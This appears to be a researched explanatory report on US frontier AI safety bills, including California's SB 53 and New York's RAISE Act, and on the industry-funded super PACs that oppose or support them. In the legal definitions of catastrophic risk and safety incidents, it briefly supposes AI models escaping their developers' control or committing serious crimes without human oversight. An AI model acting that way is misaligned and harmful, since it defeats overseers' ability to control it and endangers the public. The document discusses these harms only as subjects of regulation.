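# US AI safety and transparency bills and the industry-funded PACs that oppose them

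## What do AI safety bills try to do, and what is a super PAC?

AI safety bills in the United States are state and federal proposals that put legal duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. The main duty they share is transparency, which means a developer must publish a plan for handling severe risks and tell the government when something goes badly wrong. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, but Congress has not. Since August 2025, AI investors and executives have put large sums into political committees that oppose many such proposals. The largest is a network called Leading the Future. Other industry money, some of it from the AI developer Anthropic, backs candidates who favour safeguards. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance law, puts the industry's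 giving ahead of the 2026 midterms at over $180 million, counting money from both sides.

### Which models and which harms

These laws apply only to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained, so most bills identify frontier models by the amount of arithmetic used in training instead. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is typical. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The count includes any later training that the developer adds to an existing model.

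A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. In practice, chips run at perhaps 40% of full speed during training, so a company with 30,000 of them would reach it in a little over three months.

A rule of thumb for estimating a model's total training computation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a bit over a third of the California threshold.

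Training compute can serve as a proxy for danger because it is linked to scores on standard tests, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a legal paper from the same year, calls the method "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. For example, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. A mid-2025 list by Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a plausible range from half the threshold to twice it, and labelled the estimate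 speculative.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI assumed that the largest training runs grow about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a tenth the size of the largest run eighteen months later. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 appeared in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. One remedy is a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a roughly steady 15 or so models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule applied, because that would depend on its rivals' training runs. SB 53 keeps the fixed number and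 has a state department recommend updates every year.

The other common test is revenue, which is meant to spare small companies. SB 53 puts its heavier duties only on developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is far easier to check than compute, which has to be estimated. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue escapes the heavier duties however capable its model is, and the California legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might one day need further legislation. Some bills also consider training cost. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill's critics expected the compute threshold to cover routine models but miss dangerous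 ones that were small and efficient.

The range of harms covered is also narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or escaping its developer's or user's control. Job losses, biased decisions and deepfakes are left to other laws.

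### What a bill can require

The lightest duty is to publish a safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to post a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to "explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The enacted version also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. This gives the frameworks some force, but the requirement is weak if a company commits to little in its framework.

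Incident reporting is more demanding because the company must disclose bad news by a deadline. In California, a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If people face imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The argument for starting with these two duties is that legislators do not yet know what to mandate. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, warns that early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. It treats disclosure as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, since the technology changes too fast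 for detailed rules to keep up.

Outside evaluation means that someone other than the company does the checking. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that supporters had sought the same requirement in California and New York without success.

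A safety standard goes further because the government itself decides what the developer must achieve. For example, a 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Such standards are rare in AI partly because there is little settled practice to write into law. The best-known American guide, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary.

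Licensing is stricter still, because a company cannot put a model on the market until the government approves it. New drugs in the United States need this kind of approval from the Food and Drug Administration. None of the three states' frontier laws requires it for AI models.

Liability is hard to place on this scale because it applies after the harm, when a court decides whether the developer must pay, and how strict it is depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General seek penalties from a developer whose violation of the law caused death or serious damage. The Carnegie Endowment observed that state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency after the fight over that bill.

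### Preemption, CAISI and verification organisations

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress could replace every state AI safety law with a national rule, or bar states from regulating AI safety and set no rule of its own. A president cannot preempt state laws by order alone, but the federal government can challenge them in court, and the accounting firm KPMG (2026) warned that some might be challenged under Executive Order 14365. State law can also override local law. LegiPlex notes that SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier developers adopted after January 1, 2025.

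CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the federal government's AI testing body. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, which announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. By November 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, attributes the change to the government-wide adoption of that term. The centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including those it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it tests for. The same page gives the centre the job of guarding American technology against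 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it advocates for the industry as well as testing its models.

An independent verification organisation is a private evaluator that the government recognises. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, has a state agency designate organisations that show expertise in assessing AI risks, but it does not require developers to hire one. Under the final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fees don't depend on the result.

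Supporters liken these bodies to the accounting firms that audit public companies. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that a bad audit can destroy an auditor. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the books of a client that was paying it. Accountants also have agreed rules for what to measure, which AI evaluators mostly lack. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it still is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

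### Where a bill can stop

Some bills begin as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before anyone files it. One example in Congress is the draft Great American AI Act, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center says would require independent assessment. A draft has no bill number and nobody votes on it. When a legislator introduces it, it gets a number and goes to a committee, where most bills die without a hearing. If the committee's leaders want to advance a bill, they hold a markup, a session at which members propose changes and vote on whether to send the bill on. The full chamber votes next, but in the US Senate it usually takes 60 of 100 senators just to end debate. The other chamber must then approve identical text before the bill goes to the president or, in a state, the governor. Any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January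 2027 has to start again.

A bill can change so much before it becomes law that someone who opposed an early version might not object to the final one. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813, for example, in February 2025. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A California State Assembly analysis shows that by mid-2026 the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. The text that Newsom signed on September 9 creates no commission and allows an audit to count in court only as relevant evidence.

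A bill's wording can change even after it is signed. New York governors sometimes sign a bill once legislative leaders agree to amend it the following year. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, reached its present form this way.

### Super PACs and other election money

A candidate for Congress raises money through a campaign committee, and the law limits how much each donor can give. For 2025–26, an individual may give up to $3,500 per election, according to PolicyRisk, with the primary and the general election counted separately. A company may not give to the committee, but it can set up a PAC (political action committee) and pay its running costs. The money the PAC gives to candidates must come from voluntary gifts by people such as the company's executives and shareholders, who may each give it up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may then give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

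A super PAC, by contrast, may take any amount from individuals, companies and unions, and spend any amount urging voters to elect or defeat a candidate. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so the law calls that spending "independent expenditure". MultiState's glossary (2024) lists foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors as prohibited donors. The ban on contractors matters to AI developers that sell directly to the government.

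Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies and unions to spend on elections and a federal appeals court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, struck down limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) reasoned that year that donors cannot use a committee that never gives to candidates to get around the limits on contributions to candidates. The Campaign Legal Center counters that super PAC money can determine who is able to mount a serious campaign, even if candidates never receive it.

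Certain nonprofits can also spend money on elections, as long as politics is not their main purpose. They generally do not have to name their donors, so this spending is called "dark money". They can also give to super PACs. Super PACs must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If an executive gives to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may show only the nonprofit.

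Federal filings name anyone who directly gives a super PAC more than $200 in a year, and they show how much the PAC spent for or against each candidate. Large expenditures are reported within a day or two, but donors who give in the last weeks of a race may not be named until after the vote. A lobbying report must identify the bills a lobbyist worked on, but a super PAC's spending report doesn't list bills or give reasons for the spending. Proof that a PAC opposes a particular bill therefore usually has to come from its own statements or advertisements, and the advertisements may never mention AI.

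## Which industry-funded PACs oppose AI safety bills, and which bills have they opposed?

Leading the Future has attacked at least one frontier safety bill by name, New York's RAISE Act. For the other main bills, evidence that an industry-funded PAC opposed them is indirect or missing. Leaders of the Leading the Future network mostly argue against state AI laws as a whole, and many of the network's advertisements don't mention AI.

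### Who pays for Leading the Future

The network launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) named its backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts. The political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt founded the consultancy Targeted Victory, and Vlasto previously advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

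The network's leaders announce much larger totals than those in its filings. In April 2026 they put fundraising by the network and its affiliates at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Disclosed gifts look closer to $75 million. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, counted $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of Molly White's tracker, put the combined total for the three main super PACs at $75.8 million in mid-2026.

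Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, gave a higher figure from the filings, putting contributions from the Brockmans, the venture firm and its founders at $125 million. But she also reported that the lead committee had spent about $52 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that it finished the cycle with just over $20 million. Together these come to a little over $70 million, which fits the lower figure. The difference between that figure and the announced totals could be unpaid pledges or undisclosed gifts to the network's nonprofit arm.

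If the $75 million figure is right, two sets of donors supplied almost all the money the super PACs disclosed, and Conway, Lonsdale, Perplexity and everyone else would have given less than $1 million combined. Relying so heavily on a few people makes the network vulnerable when one of them has second thoughts, as two of the original backers did in the autumn of 2026.

The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million, but in September The New York Times reported that they had backed out, as Rozen recounts. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, attributes the decision partly to a revolt inside OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also point to anger among OpenAI's staff, which their own publication, Transformer, had helped to fuel with its reporting. In October Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway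 regretted giving to the network. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

Leading the Future's disclosed money came from individuals and an investment firm, but its opponents often treat the network as an arm of OpenAI. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign asking politicians to refuse the network's money, calls it a super PAC built by "ChatGPT & Palantir". In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had not given to any super PAC, that Brockman gave in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped to found the network. His role makes the two less clearly separate, but it is not evidence that OpenAI funded the network.

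### A structure borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future is a super PAC that mainly funds other super PACs. By early November 2026 it had paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which appeals to Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. It sent half of each sum in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It also sent $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida. Hashim and Irwin describe a newer affiliate, Building the Future, which supports data centres.

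Because the PACs are split by party, the same donors can help a Democrat through Think Big without associating that candidate with the Republicans American Mission supports. The split also adds a step to tracing an advertisement to its donors. Think Big's filings list money from Leading the Future, so a voter has to look up that second committee to find Andreessen or Brockman.

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm, is harder to trace because it can keep its donors secret. It is also the part of the network that argues most openly about AI law. It started in October 2025 to run advertisements about legislation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The following month it began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform'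 national policy* (2025).

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that the super PACs American Mission and Think Big paid for goods and services through shell companies, hiding who ultimately received the money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Most of this design comes from Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) summarises the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. The crypto industry spent over $130 million on the 2024 general elections, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The industry helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and supported the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who later voted for a major crypto bill.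 Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) also traces the approach to the crypto industry.

The threat of an attack matters as much as the spending. If one well-funded attack persuades fifty other candidates to keep quiet about AI, the PAC has influenced fifty-one races while paying for only one. Some donors on the other side gave money because they feared this. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he stepped in because politicians might be afraid to speak up against a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

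### What the network wants

Leading the Future said in its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that it would promote a policy agenda at the federal and state levels and become the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". Fortune (2025) reported that the group would help friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding AI back.

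Its stated test for a bad law is whether the law would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Nearly any safety requirement delays a release somewhat, and a legislator can't tell from the word "unduly" whether an annual audit, for example, would be acceptable.

The network is clearer that it wants AI rules set nationally rather than by each state. Vlasto called for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), and the group's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, has used similar words. Both reject what they call a patchwork of state laws. This position could allow a demanding federal safety law, and QuitGPT overstates the network's goal as destroying AI regulation "by any means".

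But its leaders have put much more effort into stopping state rules than into describing the federal ones they want. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that, apart from the privacy policy, Build American AI's website mentioned regulation only once, in a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Hashim and Irwin add that the network had supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. Someone who wanted strict national rules would have little reason to support that.

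In its statement to Curi, Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and argued that people who care about safety should therefore be building a coalition across both parties. That is a good reason to fund both Republicans and Democrats, but it doesn't establish what the coalition would vote for.

### Meta's own committees

Meta announced its own California super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, the day after Leading the Future launched, according to Future Caucus, an organisation for young legislators. In September 2025 it added a national super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, aimed at state races. Spending on state elections makes sense for a group that wants to influence AI rules, because state legislatures passed the laws in force. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*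 that super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on these elections by the following summer.

Unlike Leading the Future, Meta's committees have a single corporate sponsor. Meta runs social networks as well as training AI models, so it might support a state legislator partly because of rules on children's accounts or advertising. A donation from one of its committees is therefore weak evidence of Meta's position on frontier safety bills unless the committee names such a bill.

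### Industry money for safety bills

The main network on the other side is Public First, founded by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Its structure closely resembles its rival's. It has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. A nonprofit, Public First Action, sits above all three.

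Anthropic has given Public First Action at least $40 million. In a blog post about the first $20 million, quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, the company said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing efforts to help people understand what was at stake in AI, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Public First Action opposes federal preemption, and Amodei has called overriding state rules "too blunt".

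Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, a condition that is difficult to assess from outside. According to Koltai's figures, Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, about $24 million in all. If the condition covered everything Anthropic gave, that money came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Even if the condition was strictly observed, Anthropic's money could pay for staff and policy advertising, which would free more of the nonprofit's other money for elections.

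Some of Public First's spending is closely connected to particular bills. In October 2026 it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. In July it also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

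Tech workers support Guardrails Alliance. Its super PAC and nonprofit have raised a combined $11.7 million, according to Curi, and it has spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supports, according to Hashim and Irwin. Some Democrats object that the group opposes members of their party and could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. Tomorrow Together, a newer safety PAC, announced $4 million of spending in October.

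Supporters of AI safety regulation also use threats. In an October letter, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to be able to raise AI policy without fearing that a "Death Star" would destroy them. Candidates who doubt the need for new safety laws might see the Guardrails letter as a similar threat.

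### Why the Campaign Legal Center counts both camps

The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as "Big AI". It defines the term as companies, executives and investors that have a large financial interest in how the government regulates AI and are spending to elect people who will carry out their preferred policies. The definition applies whether they prefer light or strict regulation.

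The centre's main concern is whose views are heard. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and argues that a few very large donors can crowd out such concerns. If two groups of AI donors dominate the debate, legislators may focus on the questions that divide those donors and neglect everyone else's concerns.

Anthropic's giving also deserves a close look because, according to the Citation Needed tracker, critics suspect the company of promoting policies that would help its business. A developer that already publishes safety plans and tests its models might spend less to comply with a transparency law than a competitor starting from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public, so each has a large financial stake in the rules.

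These are good reasons to apply the same disclosure rules to both camps, but they do not show that the camps want similar laws, or that a bill is bad because Anthropic would benefit from it. The category also includes unclear cases. Engineers who give to Guardrails Alliance are neither companies nor executives, though some may own shares in the firms they hope to restrain. The centre also lists OpenAI as a donor, but in June OpenAI denied donating to any super PACs, candidates or campaigns.

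### The record, bill by bill

The clearest evidence of opposition to a specific bill concerns the RAISE Act. On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress and one of the bill's sponsors, as its first target. Moffatt and Vlasto, who run the PAC, said his legislation would "handcuff" the country, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They also told CNBC (2025) that the bill was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws".

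Think Big, an affiliate, also criticized Bores's legislation, calling it "ideological and politically motivated", and Lonsdale, a donor, dismissed Bores as a "random legislator" trying to slow the industry down, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Lonsdale's remark alone would be weaker evidence, because a donor does not speak for a PAC.

The table separates a PAC's own statements from its donors' positions. "No position established" means that evidence is missing, so the PAC may still have supported or opposed the bill. Advertisements are particularly hard to rule out because Tech Oversight Project's *Elections 2026* (2026), a library of AI super PAC advertising, notes that it cannot catalogue every digital ad.

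| Bill | Grade of evidence | What is known | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Named PAC statement | Leading the Future's leaders attacked the bill in comments to CNBC | November 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | No position established | Leading the Future opposes state-by-state rules in general | Signed September 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Donor's lobbying | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it before Leading the Future existed | 2024 |
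| SB 315 (Illinois) | No position established | Illinois was among Leading the Future's first four states | Enacted mid-2026 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | No position established | OpenAI supported this bill, which would limit developers' liability | 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | No PAC statement found | Leading the Future had endorsed one of its original sponsors | Introduced July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | No position established | No evidence either way | December 2026 |
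| MONITOR Act (federal) | No position established | No evidence either way | December 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | No position established | Leading the Future's network spent $200,000 for a co-sponsor, according to Hashim and Irwin | October 2026 |

Leading the Future's role in the two California bills is easy to overstate. The network could not have opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, the year before it launched, although Andreessen Horowitz, its largest donor, and OpenAI both argued publicly against the bill. SB 53 became law about a month after the launch. Build American AI's $10 million ad campaign calls for a national policy that might override SB 53, and Gizmodo described the campaign as aimed at state regulations such as the RAISE Act. But support for a national policy doesn't establish opposition to SB 53's specific requirements.

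The best-documented company position in Illinois is OpenAI's reported support for SB 3444, which would shield AI developers from liability if their systems caused critical harm. The report comes from jeanne-s, writing on a personal site critical of OpenAI. OpenAI is not a PAC, and supporting SB 3444 would not prove that it opposed SB 315, the separate audit law.

Another reason to distinguish OpenAI from the network is that the company's positions have changed. In June 2026 it was lobbying against any requirement that the government approve models before release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). In August, after security incidents involving its own models, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lehane (2026),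 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, then called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state bills until Congress acts. Leading the Future's position differed from OpenAI's that autumn, as it was still campaigning against state-by-state rules.

On July 23, 2026, a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal framework for the most capable models. The trade group TechNet responded that the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, and called the pair's earlier proposal a constructive starting point. TechNet represents technology executives and is not one of the super PACs, so its statement cannot fill the gap in the table.

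### Does the spending follow the bills?

The advertisements reveal little about which bills the PACs oppose. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Texas Tribune (2026) had already found during the spring primaries that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not mention it explicitly. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The same donors funded both advertisements.

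Public First's affiliates also campaigned in Texas without mentioning AI. One supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supported the Democrat Colin Allred, with messages about Donald Trump tailored to each audience.

Even the campaign against Bores, which began with a statement about a specific law, moved on to other subjects. Leading the Future spent $1 million on an advertisement about his past work at Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). This was an odd line of attack because the network's backers include a Palantir co-founder. The strategists probably thought it would move Democratic voters in Manhattan more than a complaint about safety paperwork.

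The PACs' spending can affect AI policy even when their advertisements don't mention AI. An advertisement only has to change how people vote in the election, because other politicians, who will vote on the next bill, can learn from the news who paid for it and why.

The choice of candidates might be more informative, but it seems only loosely tied to their records on safety bills. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future's network had spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. The three Democrats it endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulation. In New York it spent heavily against Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

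The network's endorsements do not match candidates' positions on the federal bills either. In April 2026 a coalition letter, published in Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), urged several House Democrats, including Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, to reject the network's endorsement. Subramanyam later became an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Gottheimer's website carries *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), in which the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the June draft that the bill developed from and said it did not meet "the enormity of the moment".

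Donors may also fund a candidate who supports a safety bill because they want access to a likely winner, hope to influence the bill's final wording, or care more about preemption than about any particular safety duty. Several of the network's choices fit the last explanation. Andy Barr, its candidate for the Senate in Kentucky, has said he supports blocking state AI regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of this spending as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, whom the network also supported, both say on their campaign websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. That phrase, like the network's own slogans, is too vague to show whether they oppose any particular bill in the table.

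## What does New York's RAISE Act require, and why did it become the first target?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents to the state. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred those developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of its text. The replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, omits that ban. Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, as its first target in November 2025, when Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the stricter text.

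### The bill the legislature passed

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed duties on "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

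Unlike California's revenue test, this test would have covered a well-funded lab with no sales. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example.

The bill also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it gains similar abilities. A distilled copy of a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its computing cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that this rule was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. It might not have reached them, because the bill's duties fell only on large developers. A company that had spent $6 million on one distilled model, and nothing on other frontier models, would have had no duties.

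The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. It had to publish a copy, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm, explain the developer's tests in detail and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

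The release ban was a single sentence that barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not mention the developer's own tests, so the attorney general could have argued that a model was too dangerous even if it had passed all of them. Transformer described the ban more narrowly, as a rule for cases where a company's own tests reveal such a risk. No official had to approve a model in advance, so the ban was a safety standard rather than a licensing requirement. The bill never defined "unreasonable", which left the standard very open-ended. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable".

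Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Near misses counted, so a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces, even if the thieves had not yet used them to hurt anyone, provided the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

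The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court to order a developer to comply. The act gave private citizens no right to sue. It was to take effect 90 days after it became law.

### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul received the bill in December and on December 9 sent it back to the legislature with a new text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes that text as nearly identical to California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused the new text. One of Lapowsky's sources described her message as "take it or leave it".

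They reached an agreement, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since the passed text relied heavily on the words "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unreasonable". Legislators could have met that objection by defining an unreasonable risk, but the agreement removed the ban instead.

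In December, Hochul signed the legislature's text, which still included the release ban and the $30 million penalty. The agreed changes came in a separate bill, which passed the Assembly on March 11, 2026, and became law on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The law firm Alston & Bird said the December text took effect on March 19. So New York seems to have had, on paper, an eight-day ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous AI models before the amendment moved the start date to 2027.

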